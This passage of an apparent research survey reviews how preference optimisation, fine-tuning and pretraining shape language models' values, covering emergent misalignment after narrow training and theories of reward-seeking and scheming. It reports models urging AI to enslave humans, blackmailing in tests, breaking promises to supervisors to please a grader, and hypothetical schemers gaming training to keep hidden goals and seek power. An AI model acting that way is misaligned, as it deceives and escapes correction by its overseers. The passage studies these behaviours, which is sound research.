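The formula for the best policy implies that a smaller $\beta$ allows the model to move further from the reference model, in DPO as in PPO. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the best policy multiplies its relative odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. The odds rise by a factor of 2.7 with $\beta = 1$ and by a factor of about 22,000 with $\beta = 0.1$.

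But Bhatia and colleagues also varied $\beta$ and reported that the results agreed with their description. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows how this could happen in practice. The size of DPO's push on the margin is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which equals $\beta/2$ at the start. Making $\beta$ smaller loosens the tie to the reference model but also weakens every update. Suppose training effectively stops once the push falls below some small tolerance $\tau$. Setting the two equal gives the margin at which the model stops:

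$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\Big)$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the push is too weak from the start and the model hardly moves. The margin is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks above that, as expected from the formula for the best policy.

Kruzhilov tested this on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, keeping the learning rate fixed. At the smallest $\beta$, 0.0005, the model stayed close to where it started. It moved furthest at 0.002, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, and at 0.01 the divergence fell to 0.54. Testing only the lower values would suggest that a larger $\beta$ lets the model move further.

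This may explain what Bhatia and colleagues saw, but their usual $\beta$ of 0.1 is far above the range in which Kruzhilov found the reversal. Learning rules such as Adam also partly hide the effect by rescaling the updates. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested values near 0.1 in a different model, and its results matched the direction the formula implies. As $\beta$ fell from 0.20 to 0.05, DPO made the model more confident in the first token of its answers, and confident errors rose from 1,595 to 1,701. Researchers therefore can't tell from $\beta$ alone how close a model stayed to its earlier version and have to measure that distance after training.

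### Algorithm or settings

PPO's small effect depended on $\beta$. When Bhatia and colleagues lowered it, the model's stances moved further. An engineer who saw only the small effect might choose PPO to preserve a model's values, then lose that protection by lowering $\beta$.

The learning rates differed too. DPO ran at $10^{-5}$, while PPO and SimPO ran at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a twentieth of that. Under Adam, the learning rate largely determines how far each update moves the weights, so DPO could have changed the model much more per step for this reason alone. Bhatia and colleagues took these settings from earlier work on what performs well, so their comparison reflects how people use the algorithms, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate.

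The starting state also affected which algorithm shifted the model's values more. When the labels favoured opposition, DPO raised opposition more than PPO on all 11 topics for the Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat. After fine-tuning on Alpaca instead, PPO raised it more on eight of the 11, including immigration, where the increase was 0.37 with PPO and 0.26 with DPO. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error, but the reversal holds for whichever model the figures describe. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that PPO largely preserves the values a model learned in fine-tuning.

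A fairer test would run each algorithm at several learning rates and several values of $\beta$, from both starting points. Researchers could then compare runs that ended with the same KL divergence from the reference model. If DPO still changed stances more than PPO in those runs, the settings could no longer explain the difference.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied both the training algorithms and the order of the training stages. They used opinion survey questions whose most common answer differed between two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, from only one group's answers to only the other's, and measured which group each model agreed with more often.

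Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to give copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings and then tried to remove them. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a roughly even mixture of answers, returned every copy to balance. DPO on an even mixture changed each copy's leaning little, and it removed a strong leaning only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other party. Early values persisted similarly in the maze agents. Some copies trained with GRPO, the algorithm used in the random-reward experiments, did not return to balance with any mixture.

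The order of the stages also affected how much a model exaggerated an imbalance in its training data. Among models whose earlier training had been balanced, those trained with DPO and then GRPO exaggerated an uneven final mixture least, while those trained with GRPO and then DPO exaggerated it considerably more. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that it gives nearly the same answer every time, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. DPO doesn't need varied answers from the model, so it works as usual after GRPO.

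### What a stance can miss

A stance is a limited measure of a value. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that imitates these examples may learn to avoid the subject rather than to see merit on both sides.

The scores can also be hard to interpret. On the topic of racism, DPO with labels favouring opposition raised the opposing stance by 0.15, but also raised the supporting stance by 0.18. Training on answers opposed to racism probably didn't make the model more racist. GPT-4o may have classified some answers about race as supporting racism when they supported something else, such as discussing the topic openly.

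Two models can also express the same opinions but differ in how easily those opinions change. Liu and colleagues compared models that all ended up favouring Democrats' answers. They told each model to disregard its earlier instructions and choose the Republicans' answer. Models that had been neutral after their first stage of training switched on 39% of the questions where they had agreed with Democrats. Those that had first favoured Republicans switched on only 2%.

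Scaling down the weight changes from the final stage had the opposite effect, switching 13% of the answers in the models that had started neutral and 59% in those that had first favoured Republicans. Undoing part of the last stage presumably brought back the earlier leaning. Neither difference would have been visible from the final opinions alone.

These tests record what a model says about immigration or politics, not what it pursues, so none of them measures an acquired value as defined at the start. A model that writes in favour of immigration might still give an immigrant and a citizen different advice about the same job offer.

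### Gemini without its later training

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) examined behaviour more directly, in much larger models. The company's interpretability team applied only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team then compared these models with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

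The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- decisions in ethical dilemmas, and how often the model realised it was in a test;
- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful;
- cheating on a programming task in which the model had to make code run faster;
- behaviour on 50,000 real prompts from users, with personal details removed.

The fine-tuned and released models behaved very similarly on all of these. This surprised the team, who concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined. They warned against applying the finding to other model families and said it might not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also said the automatic grader probably produced many false positives on the user prompts.

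Readers of the post raised other possible explanations. The later stages of Gemini's training may have done little to improve safety, so a company with more effective reinforcement learning would get a different result. The tests may also have missed the traits that reinforcement learning does change. The experiment can't show how much either stage contributed, because it did not test the pretrained models without fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to think that pretraining matters, since it found that later training weakened the effects of pretraining data on a model's alignment but did not eliminate them.

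Other model families do differ. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 29 models through training to see when each acquired its pattern of sycophancy, meaning the questions on which it changes its answer when a user disagrees. At the end of pretraining, this pattern had almost nothing in common with the released model's. In the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 families, most of it formed during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and reinforcement learning then changed it little. But in the largest OLMo-2 model, most of it formed during reinforcement learning, and in three other models it formed in the last stages of training. Sycophancy is only one trait, but these results suggest that Google DeepMind was right not to generalise from Gemini.

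### Why removing bad examples often fails

In a follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that when supervised fine-tuning produces an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that show it often works surprisingly badly.

The team studied three traits of fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash. It sometimes denied that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressed negative emotions when a user repeatedly said it was wrong. Olmo 3, an open model, showed the first two traits rarely or never after its own fine-tuning. For blackmail, this may be because Olmo seldom noticed that it had the opportunity.

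To find the source of the traits, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data, changing only which model, known as the teacher, had written the answers. The student model still doubted the date and blackmailed when the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both traits largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 had a similar effect. The teacher was therefore the main source of these two traits. Expressions of negative emotion fell with every teacher, so that trait seems to depend more on the prompts in Gemini's own fine-tuning data.

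The researchers then mixed the two models' answers. They identified 734 prompts where either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. The student doubted the date when it was trained on Gemini's answers to these prompts and Olmo's to the rest, but not when the two were swapped. But when the researchers deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's answers to all the others, the student doubted the date almost as much as before. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

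If the examples about dates are deleted, the student has no examples of how to handle dates, so its behaviour depends on what it learned from the rest of Gemini's answers. Replacing the answers in those examples instead gives it a different way to respond, much as trials that presented each cue separately corrected the two-cue learner's bias.

The researchers don't know which features of the remaining answers carry the traits. Milder versions of the behaviour may have escaped the filter, or the student may infer from all the answers together what kind of assistant would write them, and then adopt that assistant's other habits. Liu and colleagues found that opinions can spread in a similar way. They had models with different political, educational or religious leanings answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller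 models shifted towards their teachers' leanings, although the training data contained no explicit questions about opinions.

The teacher's importance also affects how to interpret the earlier comparison of Gemini models. If the answers in Gemini's fine-tuning data came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, some traits that seem to come from fine-tuning may have come from an earlier model's rewards. Removing the newest model's later training stages would not reveal this.

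Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. In another post, Google DeepMind described training Gemini 3 Flash on artificial conversations that showed traits the team wanted. The model also showed these traits in situations unlike those conversations. The team tried preference optimisation for the same purpose, but ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely without making the good ones more likely. DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers. A modified version was sometimes slightly better than fine-tuning but harder to tune, and the team decided it was not worth using.

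They also trained models on documents that described Gemini as having the desired traits. The early versions became better at listing those traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably act on them in conversation.

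## Language models that generalise broadly from narrow training

Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini suggest that a model can pick up a trait from examples that don't openly show it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case, which they first reported in February 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and the model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means harmful or deceptive behaviour that the developers did not intend.

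The training set contained 6,000 coding requests, each answered with flawed code and no comment on the flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values and, separately, for how much sense it made. Answers that made sense but scored below 30 for values counted as misaligned. They made up 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

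The researchers also trained three kinds of model for comparison:

- models trained in much the same way on secure code;
- models trained to comply with harmful requests;
- models trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching.

None of these models became broadly misaligned in the same way. The last kind learned from exactly the same code as the misaligned models, so the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent behind the examples matters. Slipping a flaw into someone's program without warning looks malicious in a way that supplying one on request does not.

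The training data doesn't have to be code either. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue 14,927 number sequences, which often produced numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences. The trained model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the test questions were formatted like the training data.

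### A narrow habit or a broad change

All 6,000 coding examples fit at least two patterns. The model could learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or to behave harmfully in general. Both would do equally well on the training data, so the model's learning bias must determine which one it learns.

A version of the two-weight learner shows how both can happen at once. Let the learner's tendency to respond harmfully be $g + c$ when the request is for code and $g$ for anything else. Training contains only requests for code and raises $g + c$ to 1. Gradient descent from zero raises $g$ and $c$ equally, to one half each, so the learner becomes half as harmful outside coding as within it. Adding harmless answers to other requests to the training set would bring $g$ back to 0 and raise $c$ to 1.

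GPT-4o also fell between the two extremes. It wrote insecure code in over 80% of its programs and gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 20% of the time. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a specific word.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which training reached the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, as judged by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang's group then tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule, which sets the size of the updates at each point in training. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using schedules in which the update size shrank steadily, restarted, or rose and fell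 in cycles.

A successful schedule would let the model learn the financial data at least as well as another schedule did, while giving less harmful answers elsewhere. The largest such advantage was 17 points out of 100 on a test of 24 questions but only about 2 points on 320 questions, so the advantage on the small test was probably noise. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions with the same problem.

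Even such a broad change may not mean that a model has acquired a value. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and most of the tests record only what a model writes.

### Predicting where misalignment will spread

After narrow fine-tuning, the same model can answer one question unrelated to that training harmfully and another well. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted much of this difference using the model's activations from before the fine-tuning. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent a prompt at each layer of the model.

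1. They ran the original model on the prompts from the narrow training set and averaged the activations from a layer near the middle, which gave a central point $\mu$.
2. They ran the same model on 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, all of which it was possible to answer in a harmful way. The distance of a prompt with activations $h$ was $$d = 1 - \cos(h, \mu)$$ which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.
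3. They fine-tuned the model on the narrow data, and GPT-5.4 scored its new answers for evil from 0 to 100.

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between evil and distance from the training data was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always got more evil answers. Before the narrow training it was only −0.07, so the pattern wasn't just a result of the model having always answered the nearby prompts badly.

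The correlation of −0.73 makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and compared the group averages, which removes much of the variation between single prompts. They also reported the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. For the three datasets of bad advice, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where it had no such link with distance.

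Zhang and colleagues used a more flexible method. They measured each test prompt's activations along 150 random directions, fitted a statistical model to the fine-tuned model's scores on some of the prompts, and predicted its scores on the rest. The predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in how harmless the answers were. Unlike Li's distance, the method needs some results from the fine-tuned model, so it cannot screen a dataset before training. It worked about as well with activations from a version of the model that had only been pretrained. Much of the structure that affects how the trained behaviour spreads must therefore already exist by the end of pretraining.

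How far misalignment spreads after narrow training seems to depend more on the kind of request than on its topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a separate copy of a model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations, then tested each copy on all 12. Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring was more likely to be harmful when tutoring about finance than when summarising a medical text.

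Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept the content the same. For example, they turned a question about the model's favourite music into a request for a function that returns its favourite music. Training on code produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the same content as conversation. This fits their distance result, since the test questions were also conversational.

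### Has the model adopted an evil character?

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model adopts an evil persona learned from its pretraining text. Betley and colleagues cite work at OpenAI that found a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o, which became more active after training on insecure code. Li and colleagues argue that if the narrow training only switched on such a persona, distance from the training data should not matter. They compared models trained on insecure code with the original models, which they made evil either by instructing them to be evil or by showing them eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and evil in each case.

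| Model | Narrow training | Evil instruction | Evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Only narrow training produced a strong negative correlation in all four models. But Olmo showed the same correlation when it was simply told to be evil, so the correlation doesn't reliably distinguish narrow training from such an instruction in a single model. The results are evidence against a character that takes over equally in every conversation, but they are compatible with one that appears more readily when a prompt resembles the training data.

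Distance also hardly predicted whether the evil score would rise or fall when the researchers added a random token to the end of a question, which could change the score by more than 50 points. A direction they fitted to the fine-tuned model's earlier answers predicted the changes better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75 across the added tokens and paraphrases of the questions.

### Features that point in similar directions

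Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose a mechanism for the spread. A feature is something a network represents internally, such as "this code is unsafe" or "this advice would hurt someone", and it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Training that strengthens one feature therefore also strengthens others that point in similar directions.

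A network with a single layer is enough to show why. It turns a prompt, written as a list of numbers $x$, into activations $Wx$, where $W$ is its table of weights. If feature $j$ has direction $u_j$, its strength is

$$a_j(x) = u_j \cdot Wx$$

Suppose a training example calls for more of a target feature, $t$. The gradient of $a_t$ with respect to the weights is $u_t x^{T}$, so a training step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta\, u_t x^{T}$ to $W$. On a new prompt $x'$, the strength of feature $j$ then changes by

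$$\Delta a_j(x') = \eta\,(u_j \cdot u_t)\,(x \cdot x')$$

The first bracket measures how similar the two features are, and the second how similar the two prompts are. If all the lists have length 1, a harmful feature with similarity 0.4 to the target, on a prompt with similarity 0.5 to the training prompt, gains 0.2 times as much as the target gained in training. Features at right angles to the target don't change. The links between colours and shapes in Brown and Young's maze agents work in much the same way.

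The formula also connects Minegishi's explanation, which concerns the first bracket, with Li's distance, which resembles the second. Real networks have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so neither bracket should predict the spread exactly.

To test their account, Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, on five models from three families. Features associated with data that causes emergent misalignment were closer to harmful features than those associated with data that doesn't. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. Removing random examples had much less effect, and removing examples picked by another language model also worked less well. This is some evidence that closeness contributes to emergent misalignment, though the removed examples may also have been the most harmful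 in ways the other model missed.

Li and colleagues found that misaligned models don't all change in the same way, which this account allows. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated the direction that separated its harmful answers from its harmless ones. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

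### How robust the effect is

Part of the original effect's size came from the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's group had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the group had fixed in advance, the rate was 6% instead of 20%.

Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 neutral sentence openings for models to complete, and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds. Both have more than 200 billion weights. Three other open models showed it with one seed.

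Insecure code may be an unusually weak cause of misalignment in smaller models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, on 13 datasets. The average rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions was zero for models trained on insecure code, but above zero for several other datasets. They found no clear relationship between a model's size and its overall susceptibility.

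Their benchmark, called EMERGE, measures eight kinds of misalignment separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. It leaves out test questions from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. These controls barely changed, so neither the test questions nor the act of fine-tuning can explain the effect. If a behaviour's rate was $r$ before the narrow training and $r'$ afterwards, its score is

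$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5, the same as a rise from zero to 50%. This makes the deception scores look large, because the original models already answered around half of those questions or more deceptively.

A single misalignment rate showed fairly well how much a model had changed, but was a poor guide to the ways in which it had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Some apparent misalignment may also be lost ability. The most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, scored nearly seven percentage points worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so some of its false answers may have been mistakes. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their results don't show how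 much a second run would differ.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned most of the coding task before they became broadly misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. Across all the affected runs, the last safe checkpoint retained 93% of the task on average, but only 75% in the worst case. They counted a checkpoint as safe if they found no statistically significant difference in misalignment, so they could have missed a small one. Betley and colleagues had concluded that early stopping would not be a simple remedy, because a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving at coding after misalignment appeared.

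The evidence that misalignment is easy to reverse also has problems. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, as expected. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse this, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again. The experiments used one model and mainly one dataset. Their results cast doubt on the speed and permanence of the recovery, but not on the original misalignment.

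Askin and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmless examples from almost any of their 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero. Standard tests may still miss any misalignment that remains. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model passed the usual tests but still occasionally gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding data. In the two-part learner above, this would be like lowering $g$ to zero but leaving some of $c$.

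### What comes from pretraining

The success of activations as predictors shows that the model's state before the narrow training matters, but not why, because the pretraining data, the architecture and the learning rule all helped produce those activations. Separating their effects requires models that differ in only one of the three.

*Alignment Pretraining* compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, pretrained on largely the same text except for the material about AI. Before any further training, the model given ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 45% of test scenarios, while the one given extra stories about well-behaved AI did so in 9%. All four models then went through the same further training, followed by fine-tuning on narrow sets of harmful advice. All of them became emergently misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

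How well a model behaves at the start can therefore be a poor guide to how it will generalise from new examples. But the extra stories made up only about 1% of the pretraining text, and all four models were also trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary web pages, which could have taught them that different kinds of harmful behaviour go together.

When Betley and colleagues took a Qwen model that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on insecure code, it also became misaligned, so safety training after pretraining isn't the sole cause of broad misalignment. The model answered every question with code, so they embedded the test questions in a programming task. This makes it harder to tell broad misalignment from the insecure code the model had learned to write.

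Askin and colleagues removed the influence of web text by training a model on an invented language. Each prompt was a sequence of made-up steps, and each task required the model to repeat certain steps. Every task had two acceptable answers, such as the last step or the first. The researchers called one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither meant anything. They pretrained a small network from scratch on both kinds of answer, fine-tuned it to always give the aligned one, and then trained it to give the misaligned one for a single combination of task and topic.

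The switch spread to other topics, so some broad generalisation can happen in a model that was never trained on text about good and evil. For the easiest task, it spread to 15% to 18% of answers on other topics, and the share of misaligned answers in pretraining made little difference. For the hardest task, raising that share from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread from about 7% to 15%. The architecture and learning rule stayed the same throughout, so this increase must come from the pretraining data, but the experiment can't show how much of the remaining spread comes from the architecture or the learning rule.

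Architecture may affect a model's susceptibility. In the EMERGE tests, Qwen3.8-27B had a susceptibility of 0.001 and Ministral-3-14B had one of 0.565 after fine-tuning on the same data with the same settings. Only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers use ordinary attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different parts of a text. The fine-tuning method left the corresponding parts of the other 48 layers unchanged, which may have limited its effect. But Qwen3.8-27B also had different pretraining data from the other models, so Domingues and colleagues can't attribute its resistance to architecture. A method that changed all of its weights might also produce a different result.

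The evidence on learning procedures is also incomplete. Zhang's schedules changed the size of the updates but not the rule that calculates them. Askin and colleagues compared three ways for a student model to learn from a misaligned teacher on harmless prompts. Before training, 6.7% of a Llama student's answers were misaligned. This rose to 57.6% when the student imitated the teacher's text, 71.5% when it matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and 67.2% when it wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored each token. The methods gave the student different amounts of information about the teacher, so the procedure alone may not explain the differences.

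None of these experiments changed the architecture while keeping the pretraining data the same. Askin's artificial language would suit such a test because the network is small enough to pretrain many times. Researchers could pretrain a second architecture on the same sequences until it performed each task as well as the first, then repeat the narrow training and compare how far the switch spread.

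## Predicting the motives of more capable AI systems

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers explained a model's behaviour after training it. Developers would also like to predict what a more capable system will pursue. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to do this, called the behavioral selection model. It combines how much reward a motive's behaviour earns in training with how likely the learner is to develop that motive in the first place.

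Mallen and Shlegeris use "motive" to mean something that makes an AI favour actions it believes will lead to a particular outcome. This is close to an acquired value, but the agent's beliefs also matter. They use the term to describe behaviour and do not assume that a network stores its motives in a separate part.

### How training selects motives

Their example is an agent that writes code. Its reward in each training task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. They draw the consequences of its actions as a causal graph, which in simplified form is

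$$\text{code} \to \text{tests passed and score} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence} \to \text{long-term outcomes}$$

A motive's influence here means how much it affects the AI's behaviour when people use the AI after training. Reward leads to influence because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced the rewarded actions. To predict whether a motive will survive training, one finds what it aims for on the graph and checks whether pursuing that would also increase the motive's influence.

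Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can raise the number only by passing tests, the motive leads it to do what training rewards, so training strengthens the motive. But if it can edit the file without changing the reward used in training, the motive gains no influence.

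An AI can earn the highest possible reward with any of three kinds of motive. It can seek reward for its own sake. It can be what researchers call a schemer, which has a long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and collects reward so that training doesn't change that goal. Or it can have a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests when there are tests and scoring well with the reward model when there is one.

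Suppose a faulty test demands the answer 7 when the right answer is 8. All three kinds of AI write 7. An AI that wants to write correct code, as its developers intended, writes 8 and earns less. The three only come apart in other situations:

| Motive | Offered a high reward for openly harmful behaviour | In use, with no grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Accepts | May act as if it were still in training |
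| Long-term goal | Refuses if accepting would get it retrained | Looks for safe chances to gain power |
| Mixture of drives | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives |

Since all three earn the same reward, other factors must determine which one an AI develops. Mallen and Shlegeris call these factors implicit priors. They include learning biases and whatever the model learned in pretraining.

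For example, suppose the mixture of drives starts with 94% of the influence, reward-seeking with 5% and the long-term goal with 1%. Each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward it earns, and then rescales the three to total 100%.

| | Mixture of drives | Reward | Long-term goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| All earn 1, any number of rounds | 94% | 5% | 1% |
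| Mixture earns 0.9, after 30 rounds | 44% | 47% | 9% |
| Mixture earns 0.9, after 100 rounds | 0.1% | 83% | 17% |

Selection almost eliminates the mixture once it earns slightly less reward than the others. Reward-seeking and the long-term goal always earn the same reward, so reward-seeking stays five times as influential as the long-term goal.

An AI with a mixture of drives might get less reward when training includes unfamiliar tasks, because it has no suitable drive for them. The other two kinds of AI can work out what the grader will reward. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, though, one drive for each may be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to select fully for the best-rewarded motives. Many current models never discover some ways of cheating that training would have rewarded, so they stay closer to their pretrained behaviour.

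### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Turner argued in 2022 that we should not expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that mainly pursue reward. The argument was about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, so it does not rule out Gwern's view, which *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

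People often expect AI agents to aim for reward because training selects for high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't make that their main aim. Selection for reward also favours pursuing anything that always accompanies it, just as the rat got the same food whether it followed the lamp or the tone.

Theorems also show that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the learner tries every action often enough, which no agent can do in the real world. Turner compares an untried action to cocaine, which can't addict someone who never tries it. Likewise, a capable agent that cares about picking up litter would have a reason not to press its own reward button, much as the juice drinker in shard theory would refuse to wirehead.

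Critics answered that this works only if doing the task as intended almost always earns the most reward. An AI trained on human ratings can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. An AI that avoids a reward button can still make these small gains, and training keeps favouring the AI that does.

Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument. In 2022 Turner assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so reinforcement learning would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. That may be true of a maze agent, but a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. It may also have read that clever AIs chase reward, and may imitate them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't make it a model's main motive.

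*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves users looks just like one that serves the grader. The researchers therefore gave models beliefs in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what someone else wants.

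Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise.

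| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The checkpoints came from a capabilities-only training run with no safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

The researchers also used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew during training. The outcomes of conflicts among the other three changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The grader's advantage grew clearly in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

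Models shifted further towards the grader's preference after training that rewarded cheating. On one style choice, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model has only narrow drives and that its beliefs about the grader don't matter. They don't meet Turner's standard, because nobody offered the models a reward for leaving the task undone. They also can't show why the models follow the grader, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so a schemer would pass the same test.

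### Simplicity and speed

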